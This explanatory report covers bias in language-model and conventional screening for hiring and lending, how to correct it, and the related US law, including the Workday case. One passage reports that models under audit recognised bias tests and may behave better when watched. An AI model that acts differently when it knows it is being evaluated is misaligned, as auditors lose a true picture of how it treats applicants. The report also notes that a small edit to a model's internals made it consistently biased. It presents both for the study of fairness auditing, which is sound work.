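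After editing, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability across many academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In tests that had shown little bias before editing, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The smallest model's loss is large enough to matter. MMLU also doesn't measure whether an edited model still recognises a good candidate, so an employer would have to check that separately.

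The main obstacle to editing a model is getting access to its weights. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open-weight models, and an employer that uses a closed model would need the provider to make the edit.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gives a reason to look inside a model even when its decisions seem fair. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with each pair identical except for racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the groups' activations grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations at a sensitive layer reversed nearly all decisions in some tests.

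In Gemma, pushing applications with White names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while pushing in the opposite direction changed few. Qwen2.5-14B showed the reverse pattern, and checking approval rates would not have revealed the asymmetry in either model.

These interventions were much stronger than anything an ordinary file would cause, since the researchers multiplied the average difference by up to 40. They reveal a vulnerability, not unfair treatment in normal use. The vulnerability could still matter to a lender that modifies a model, because the researchers made Gemma consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. The researchers also failed to trace the racial signal to specific features, so editing a single direction may not remove all of it.

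### Choosing examples, fine-tuning or using a conventional model

A prompt can include past cases with their outcomes, which the model uses as a guide. Supporters of this approach think well-chosen examples can make decisions fairer and more accurate. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing examples with eight conventional corrections, using data on census incomes, reoffending and credit-card defaults.

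Each prompt contained 16 examples. Some methods chose them at random or took equal numbers from each group and outcome. Another changed some outcomes to weaken the link between group and success. The most elaborate method sorted past cases into clusters, then repeatedly recombined sets of examples to find ones that gave accurate and fair predictions. The table gives some results for men and women in the census data, using GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024.

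| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Random examples | 77.5% | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Balanced examples | 78.0% | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| Examples with changed outcomes | 70.3% | 21.0 | 15.5 |
| Balanced examples found by search | 81.7% | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Language model fine-tuned on all records | 87.1% | 16.8 | 5.5 |
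| Conventional models, no correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Conventional models, average of eight corrections | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Random examples did about as well as balanced ones, so most of the improvement came from having examples at all. The search produced the smallest gaps, but its figures imply the model identified only a little over a third of people with high incomes. The corrected conventional models identified nearly 60%. If the model were choosing who gets a loan, the search would have narrowed the gap partly by refusing more people who deserved one.

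Across all the datasets, the conventional corrections left gaps 48% to 60% smaller on average, depending on the fairness measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Li and colleagues repeated the census tests with four models from 2025 or early 2026 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking). The conventional corrections were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

These averages include some poor ways of choosing examples, so they understate how well language models perform with carefully chosen ones. With one set of examples found by search, GPT-5 reached 82.7% accuracy and a gap of 7.4 points between men's and women's true positive rates. These results are close to the conventional average, although the gap in selection rates was larger, at 16.3 points.

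Earlier studies had reported better results for example selection. Li and colleagues found that these studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and outcome. Switching from a balanced test set to a random sample of the census data increased the gap in selection rates by 138% on average.

In the lending table, for example, the lender approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 20 points. If a tester resampled the applicants so that half of each group would repay, the same policy would approve 35.8% of group A and 23.2% of group B. The gap would shrink to 12.6 points without any change in how the lender decides.

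Balancing the test set should not affect true positive rates, because these compare only people with the same outcome. In the census data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was about the same on both test sets, at 9.3 points on the balanced one and 8.9 on the random one. The gap between racial groups was 9.0 points on the balanced set and 17.2 on the random one, but chance could explain much of that difference because a random sample of 512 people includes few high earners from the smaller group. Balanced test sets therefore mainly make a method's results look better on demographic parity.

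Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the organisation's own records. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and got much better results than with examples alone. On the reoffending data, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate than the conventional models, but its true positive rates differed by 61.8 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 23.6 points for the uncorrected conventional models.

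Pre-processing corrections, such as reweighing, reduced the fine-tuned models' gaps by about 40% on average. Even with pre-processing, fine-tuning was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took an hour per run, which a lender could easily afford, so the lack of a clear gain in fairness is a better reason to prefer a conventional model than the expense.

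That conclusion applies to data in tables, where each fact already has its own column. A résumé is free text, which most conventional models can't use directly. An employer could have a language model extract facts such as years of experience and let a conventional model score them. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that the language model's bias can still affect decisions in such hybrid systems, so the employer would need to test the extracted facts as well as the final scores.

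### Why studies find bias in opposite directions

Some studies find that language models favour White or male applicants, and others find the opposite. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models using the same method. They tested for racial bias with about 24,000 pairs of applications per model, and tested thirteen of the models for gender bias with about 48,000 pairs per model. The table shows the difference between groups in the share of applicants each model would call for a phone interview.

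| Model | Release year | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | Favours White by 2.12 points | Favours men by 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | Favours women by 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Favours Black by 0.61 | Favours women by 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | Favours Black by 3.01 | Favours women by 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | No clear gap | Favours women by 0.53 |
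| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | Favours Black by 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | No clear gap | Favours women by 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | Favours Black by 1.04 | Favours women by 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Favours Black by 0.70 | Favours women by 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | Favours Black by 0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Favours Black by 1.04 | Favours women by 0.63 |
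| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | Favours Black by 0.67 | Favours women by 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Favours Black by 1.60 | Favours women by 0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in 2025. Given the number of models tested, the small racial gaps for Gemini and Grok and the small sex gap for Gemma could be due to chance. For comparison, employers in a field experiment at 108 large US companies favoured White-sounding names by 1.6 points.

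Developers train models to avoid discriminatory answers. Gao and colleagues think this training may have overcorrected at first and later become more even-handed, which could explain the reversal after 2023. This is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023 and didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

The question put to the model can also affect which gender it favors. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, an older generation of models mostly from 2023. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended paying her less.

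*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral estimated higher salaries for men, by 1% to 3%. The male and female résumés differed in descriptive words as well as names, and the words explained part of the gap. Still, GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for men in this study but favored women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' study, so its bias on one question doesn't show which sex it will favor on the other.

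A model's racial bias may also depend on whether a name or a neighbourhood suggests the applicant's race. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names when screening job applicants, but it denied more mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Developers may have trained it to be careful about names but not about neighbourhoods. Hiring and lending also differ in other ways, so these two results can't establish the cause. They do show the danger of applying the same correction everywhere. Lowering Black applicants' scores to offset the preference found in hiring could widen the gap in mortgage denials.

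### Whether the findings apply to current models

Audits of newer models have found smaller effects. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on hiring, lending and medical triage: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. None of the 36 planned tests showed a significant difference between groups after adjusting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 points, which is within the range expected by chance.

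Models may behave well because they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. The researchers therefore took their ranking results from applications of varying quality, with the names spread evenly among them. The models described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no significant gap.

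Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers estimated for race or sex. An employer can address this by shuffling the order of applicants or by asking the model about one applicant at a time.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on hiring. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with applicants' demographic details. But GPT-6 Luna's results varied so much between identical runs that a bias could have gone unnoticed. On a measure of changes to the top-five shortlist, altering demographic details gave results between 24.5% and 50.0%, while rerunning the model with no alterations gave 29.6%. Averaging several runs would make both the decisions and the audit more reliable, but would cost more.

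These results are encouraging, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company descriptions or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Older models also looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added such details. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use on pairs of its own past applications, with only the name changed between the two copies. If the model gives different answers for one pair in ten, the employer would need roughly 900 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a three-point gap in acceptance rates.

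## Can adjusted outputs match a retrained model?

Cruz and Hardt tested thousands of models and found no method that did better than adjusting a model's outputs with well-chosen thresholds for each group. This result conflicts with many researchers' expectation that a retrained model will do better. Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds in 2016, and by Cruz and Hardt's account, hundreds of papers have since claimed to improve on them. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues concluded that a model generally has to take fairness into account during training to be both fair and accurate.

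Whether an organisation adjusts outputs or retrains the model, the goal here is to equalise error rates with the least loss of accuracy. Group-specific thresholds don't change how people are ranked within a group. If an organisation already has scores and is allowed to use a person's group, retraining can therefore help only by ranking people within a group more accurately.

### When thresholds are provably enough

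Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholds are sufficient when the scores are the best possible estimates from the available features, including group. Approving the people most likely to repay first gives the highest true positive rate for a given false positive rate, and a threshold on the true probability does this. Any other rule gives a point on or below the group's ROC curve, so thresholds, with a lottery where necessary, can match or improve on that rule.

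In the lending table, the score bands give the true repayment rates, and the best equalised-odds policy earns 26.1 units. A lender that retrained on the same bands and groups, using any method, couldn't earn more under equalised odds.

Real scores are estimates of the true probabilities, but the theorem has an approximate version. If the scores are close to those probabilities in squared error, the best thresholds are close to the best fair rule. How close real scores come is an empirical question.

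Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in which thresholds fail. In one, half of all applicants repay, 90% of repayers belong to group 1, and 90% of defaulters belong to group 0. Savings predict repayment slightly less well than group membership does. In both groups, 80% of repayers have savings and 80% of defaulters don't. A yes-or-no model trained to make as few errors as possible approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, because savings never outweigh group membership.

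Someone who sees only these decisions can't tell two members of the same group apart. The only way to equalise the error rates is to treat everyone alike, for instance by approving them all, and half of those decisions will be wrong. A model trained under a constraint could ignore group and approve people with savings. It would be wrong only 20% of the time, with the same error rates in both groups.

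The failure disappears if the model supplies accurate scores. These are the chances of repayment in the example:

| | Has savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97.3% | 69.2% |
| Group 0 | 30.8% | 2.7% |

A threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 approves exactly the people with savings. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) draws the same distinction between post-processing that adjusts yes-or-no predictions and post-processing that sets thresholds on a score. The optimality guarantee applies to the best possible score.

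Adjusting thresholds can fail even when the model produces a score. In Woodworth and colleagues' other example, the model is allowed only one feature. It uses group membership, so everyone in a group gets the same score, and thresholds again can't separate people with savings from people without. A lender that insists on a very short scorecard could have a milder form of this problem, which it can check for by looking at how much scores vary within each group.

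### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Thresholds work well in theory, yet many papers reported beating them. Cruz and Hardt blame two errors in how researchers made the comparison.

One error is to compare methods that leave different gaps in error rates. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while constrained training typically leaves some gap. In the lending table, profit is 28.6 units when true positive rates are exactly equal and 30.5 when a five-point gap is allowed. A researcher who compared thresholds that equalise the rates exactly with a retrained model that leaves a five-point gap could credit retraining with 1.9 units that come entirely from the looser requirement.

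The other error is to start from different models. Suppose that constrained gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, is 80% accurate, while logistic regression with adjusted thresholds is 78% accurate at the same gap. Gradient boosting tends to be more accurate on tabular data anyway, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the constraint helped.

Cruz and Hardt's remedy is a procedure they call unprocessing:

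1. Take a model trained with a fairness method and keep its scores.
2. Choose a threshold for each group that makes the decisions as accurate as possible, ignoring the gap. This recovers an unconstrained model from the constrained one.
3. Compare the accuracy of all the unconstrained models, including those that never had a constraint.
4. Take the scores of the most accurate one and choose new thresholds for each permitted gap.

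A fairness method's model will do well in the third step if the method has produced a better ranking. If the method has only shifted decisions between groups, unprocessing will undo the shift and remove the apparent advantage.

### What 11,000 models showed

Cruz and Hardt used four learning algorithms: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, including both versions of Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training. Not every combination works, which left 16 pairings plus the four algorithms on their own. They trained each of these 20 with 50 different settings, for 1,000 models per test.

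Five of the six datasets came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health coverage and whether someone had moved. The sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000 people. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, so with the medical survey there were 11 tests and 11,000 models. The work took 20,526 hours of processor time.

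In every test, the researchers picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, adjusted its thresholds, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data. At every gap size, the adjusted model matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty.

Fairness methods still had some use. In the main tests, ordinary gradient boosting produced the most accurate model for income and health coverage. For the other three census tasks, the most accurate model came from combining gradient boosting with a fairness method, whose constraint Cruz and Hardt then removed. They suggest that some fairness methods may benefit from using far more computing than ordinary training, and cite other research in which fairness constraints improved learning about small subgroups. The procedure they tested involved searching through 1,000 models, so an organisation that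 trains one ordinary model and adjusts its thresholds isn't quite following it.

Cruz and Hardt also used unprocessing on the income data to see what constrained training had changed. The constrained and unconstrained models had very different gaps and accuracy before unprocessing, but overlapped afterwards. The unconstrained models barely changed, as you would expect if their scores were already calibrated in each group. So constrained training seems to have worked largely by shifting the effective thresholds, which took much more computation than adjusting them directly.

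The four-group census tests are much more convincing than the two-group or medical tests, because the gaps were larger (38 points for income) and the datasets were very large. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model's gap was already below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below one point on two, which left little for any method to correct. The medical data had such wide margins of error that a tie there is weak evidence.

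### When the decision can't use a person's group

A lender that isn't allowed to use applicants' groups could set one threshold for everyone. But applicants with the same score would then get the same decision, so the lender couldn't favour group B's Mid applicants over group A's.

The lender can do better by using other facts in the file. Suppose 30 of group B's 40 Mid applicants live in the north of a city, compared with 10 of group A's 40, and half of Mid applicants repay whether or not they live there. The lender keeps its existing loans and approves a random 71% of northern Mid applicants. Both groups' true positive rates rise to 68.2%. This takes about 28 extra loans, which lose an average of 1 unit each. When the lender knew everyone's group, raising group B's rate to match group A's cost only 16.1 units.

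The cost depends on how well an applicant's address predicts their group. If 24 of group B's Mid applicants and 16 of group A's lived in the north, approving all 40 would cost 40 units and still leave a gap of more than four points.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) gives a general analysis of how many more errors a model learned from limited data must make than the best possible fair rule, if the gap between groups has to stay below a chosen limit with high probability. Group-blind decisions add further errors because people's unobserved group has to be predicted, and some predictions are wrong. With a very strict limit, these further errors may stop shrinking towards zero, and the model can become practically useless.

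A retrained group-blind model faces the same difficulty, since it isn't given anyone's group either. Hou and Zhang's own method adjusts the outputs of an existing model. For two groups, they prove that no method can improve on its worst-case performance by more than a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data.

Output adjustment does lose some of its simplicity. The best group-blind rule sets each person's threshold from their chances of being in each combination of group and outcome. The organisation therefore has to train a second model to estimate those chances, and it needs each applicant's features as well as their score. A customer who receives only scores from a vendor would have to obtain the features separately.

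Yang and colleagues used this rule to design both kinds of correction. Their output adjustment puts the estimated chances into the formula for each person's threshold. Their training method uses the same chances to weight each possible error, then trains a new model to minimise the total weighted error. In theory, both lead to the best fair rule. In tests on census incomes and the COMPAS reoffending data, the training method often gave the better trade-off, with a larger advantage on COMPAS.

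Yang and colleagues suggest that group-blind methods fell further behind group-aware ones on COMPAS because the dataset may be too small to estimate these probabilities well. The same problem could explain why retraining did better. The output adjustment uses the estimates directly, so any error in them affects the decision, while training a new model might smooth out some of the errors. But this comparison covered only two datasets, and Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of known faults in how its records were collected. The result is a reason to try retraining when data are scarce and decisions must be group-blind. It doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt, who tested group-aware thresholds on much larger datasets.

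### Images, several classes and combined corrections

Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text. Hardt and colleagues' theorem would still apply to accurate scores, but a neural network that relies on misleading image backgrounds might produce scores that predict poorly within a group, like those in Woodworth and colleagues' examples.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extended the theory to decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as sorting people into several income brackets. They developed a group-blind training method and a group-blind output adjustment, and proved that both approach the best possible trade-off as the data and the estimates improve. Having more than two outcomes is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer retraining.

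Their experiments used three tabular datasets and one image dataset of celebrity faces, CelebA. Each of their methods generally did better than earlier methods of the same kind. However, they evaluated training methods and output adjustments separately, so we can't tell from the main results which kind is better for images.

They tested whether using both methods is better than using one. On two of the tabular datasets, they trained a model under a constraint until its gap fell below a chosen level, then adjusted its outputs to reduce the gap further. This improved results slightly in some cases, but the results mostly fell between those of the two methods used alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that training changes what the model represents internally, while adjustment changes only its outputs. A simpler reason may be that both methods are meant to reach the same optimum, so once one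 gets close, the other can add little.

Woodworth and colleagues had a different reason for combining corrections. A constraint that holds in the training data won't hold exactly for new people, and exact equality can be too strict even for the training data. If the data contain two creditworthy people in one group and three in the other, the true positive rates can be equal only if the model approves all five or none. They therefore split the data in half, train under an approximate constraint on one half and use the other half to correct the remaining gap. They prove that this makes nearly the best use of a limited sample, but also show that the training step is computationally intractable in general. An organisation might still adjust a retrained model's outputs to reduce the remaining gap, without expecting much improvement in accuracy.

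### Making the comparison match the use

A method can score best on a benchmark and still be unusable for a particular organisation. *ABCFair* argues that researchers should compare methods only under the conditions of the intended use: which stage the organisation can change, when it has access to protected attributes, how it defines the groups, which fairness measure it wants, and whether it needs decisions or scores. Its benchmark covers ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's thresholds.

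Whether decisions or scores were needed made a large difference. One test on the health coverage data required the rate of positive predictions in every sex, age and race category to be within 10% of the overall rate. The thresholds met this limit with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the uncorrected model. The only other method to meet it was Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training, with 49.6% accuracy. That is surprisingly low, since the method did fairly well in Cruz and Hardt's study, so it may reflect how the benchmark ran it.

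The methods ranked differently when the test measured scores. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It was 81.2% for the uncorrected model and fell to between 68% and 70% with the thresholds, which replace each detailed score with a yes or no. One in-processing method kept it at 81.2% while meeting every limit on the gap. So if a caseworker will read the score before deciding, a method designed for scores is more suitable than one that produces only decisions.

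*ABCFair* also suggests that nearly all these studies may mismeasure accuracy, because the labels they test against can themselves be biased. It includes a dataset of 856 school pupils, labelled with both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and how the pupil actually did. The researchers trained models on the guesses, which they expected to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

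The dataset is small, but the point also applies to Cruz and Hardt's result. They selected the model that best predicted the recorded outcome. If the record is a biased measure of what the organisation cares about, the theorem and the experiments are about the wrong target, and retraining on the same record has the same problem.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on artificial records designed to protect privacy. The software that generates the records adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect them. This noise makes a model's scores less accurate, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect output adjustment to work best.

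Adjusted outputs usually matched or beat retrained models in tests by Angelozzi and Arcolezi. They combined accuracy and the gap between groups into a single measure, then ran 11,088 paired comparisons of the best method from each stage under the same conditions. Output adjustment beat pre-processing 72.8% of the time and in-processing 79.2% of the time. They think this is because output adjustment works on the model's predictions, while the other methods have to learn a correction from distorted data.

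The adjustments may have had an advantage because the researchers tuned them on real records, but the conclusions didn't change when they repeated the tests with privacy-protected records. The successful adjustments change decisions according to a person's group, so an organisation that must ignore group membership can't use them. One of them, reject-option classification, also makes decisions worse for some people in the better-off group by design, and the combined measure doesn't show who gained and who lost.

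### When retraining is worth trying

An organisation that makes yes-or-no decisions from tabular data, has accurate scores and is allowed to use people's group membership should start by adjusting thresholds. Calculating them from existing scores usually takes seconds. The organisation can also change the permitted gap between groups later without retraining, whereas Cruz and Hardt found that the gaps left by constrained training varied widely.

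The case for retraining is stronger when scores barely vary within a group, when staff will use the scores themselves, or when decisions must be group-blind and there are few past cases to learn from. If the only obstacle is that a vendor supplies yes-or-no answers rather than scores, asking for the scores is probably cheaper than commissioning a new model.

An organisation that can retrain can use its own data to train ordinary and constrained models with the same number of settings, unprocess them all and compare their accuracy on cases it has set aside. If a constrained model is clearly more accurate, the organisation should use that model's scores and choose thresholds for them. If not, it can keep the ordinary model.

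The main open question is why retraining did better in Yang and colleagues' group-blind tests. Researchers could compare retraining and adjustment on samples of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 people from the census income data, using the same starting model, estimates of group membership and limits on the gap. If the advantage of retraining disappears in the larger samples, it probably came from poor estimates, and organisations with plenty of data could ignore it. If it persists, retraining is finding something that adjustment misses. A similar comparison on face images would cover the case that Cruz and Hardt left open.

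## Which corrections are possible and lawful

Separate thresholds for each group did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests, but an organisation can use them only if it knows each person's group when it makes the decision, and many organisations don't. In the United States, an organisation that does know may break the law by using that information, even to close a gap between groups that could get it sued.

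### What each correction requires

*A Resource-Aware Taxonomy of AI Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Loreti, Calegari and Milano, 2026) classifies corrections by whether an organisation has to control the data, the training, or the interface and decisions once the system is in use. The table applies this classification to the main corrections covered so far. Protected attributes have their own column because an organisation can own all its data and still not know anyone's race.

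| Correction | Data | Protected attributes | Training | Interface or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | Records of a better outcome | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Reweigh or relabel records | Training records | During training | Needed | Not needed |
| Train under a constraint or penalty | Training records | During training | Needed | Not needed |
| Recalibrate everyone's scores together | Past scores and outcomes | Not needed | Not needed | Control of scores |
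| Set a threshold for each group | Past scores and outcomes | At every decision | Not needed | Control of thresholds |
| Hide identifying details | Applicants' files | Not needed | Not needed | Control of what the model receives |
| Change reviews, appeals or what a score triggers | Little | Not needed | Not needed | Control of the human process |

Even where the table says "not needed", the organisation has to know some people's groups afterwards to check whether a gap has closed.

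A bank that built its own credit model controls the data, the training and the threshold, so its main practical limit is whether it has data on protected attributes. US rules require lenders to ask mortgage applicants about race and sex, but generally forbid them from asking applicants for credit cards and personal loans. The bank could therefore reweight its mortgage records by race, but not its credit card records, because they don't include race.

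Lenders and regulators often fill this gap by estimating race from a person's surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood (these numbers are invented). Multiplying the two gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Over thousands of applicants, such probabilities can give a rough estimate of a disparity between racial groups. They are a poor basis for treating individuals differently, since guessing "Black" would be wrong for one in seven people with her surname and neighbourhood. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* cites criticism that the method has high error rates for racial minorities.

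An employer that rents a screening tool can't retrain the model, though it knows whom it hired and may have applicants' answers to voluntary questions about race and sex. It can turn the tool off for some jobs, change the tool's inputs, or have staff read some of the lowest-ranked applications. Any other correction requires help from the vendor, which may not accept responsibility for the problem.

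### Who is responsible for a rented tool

Workday, a US company that sells recruitment software, is defending a closely watched lawsuit on this question. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests that nobody read it.

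Workday argued that it only supplies software and that discrimination law doesn't cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), at an early stage of the case when she had to assume the allegations were true. She reasoned that federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and that a vendor can become an agent when employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants.

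She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. If they didn't know and the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling doesn't make every vendor an agent. Lin distinguished tools that recommend some candidates and reject others from software that applies the employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose filter only removes applicants without a required nursing licence would probably not be an agent.

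In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a vendor's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

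The information needed to find a fault is also divided between organisations. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, although some organisations the plaintiffs had asked for data told them to get it from Workday.

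Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results privileged. That may be sensible for a defendant, but a customer can't correct a fault described only in a privileged file. An employer should therefore negotiate access to test results before it signs the contract.

The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin to reject class actions that could cover millions of applicants and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who allege age discrimination. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. It also says applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

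This is a serious argument about causation, but we can't tell from a list of rejections whether the two kinds of employer rejected older applicants at different rates. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained didn't include it. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

### Treatment and impact

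US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job.

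Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
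3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Lending cases have followed a similar pattern. The lender in the lending table approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap that might satisfy the first step. The lender could reply that each Mid loan loses 1 unit on average. The claim should then fail unless somebody finds a model that earns as much with a smaller gap, so the search for less discriminatory models matters in court. A large gap is not illegal in itself, but a lender that ignores one can be breaking the law.

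Suppose the lender equalises the true positive rates by approving 16 Mid applicants from group B. It then rejects an applicant from group A with the same 50% score solely because of her group, which is disparate treatment even though the lender was trying to help.

The rule for hiring is more explicit. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported some applicants' aptitude-test results as percentiles within their own racial group, which is called race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. Employers may not adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as the result of such a test, the ban rules out group-specific thresholds. It also seems to rule out recalibrating scores separately for each group, even where that would make them more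 accurate.

Age is not on that list, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that federal age-discrimination law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer that finds an age gap like the one alleged against Workday therefore has more freedom to correct it, at least under federal law.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer trying to avoid one kind of discrimination can commit the other. New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam for firefighters, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

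### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, affirmed that existing law covers automated systems and pointed to guidance on how hiring software can cause disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

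The biggest change for lenders is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. A final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reversed this from 21 July 2026. Under the new wording, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group.

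The new interpretation still forbids neutral criteria designed or applied as proxies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. This could make some corrections unlawful. For example, the lender that approved extra Mid applicants in the north of a city chose the address as a proxy to help group B.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, the most direct lawful route to group-aware lending. The Act allows these programmes to extend credit to people who would probably not get it on ordinary terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. NCLC notes that the requirements for non-profit programmes and those authorised by law haven't changed.

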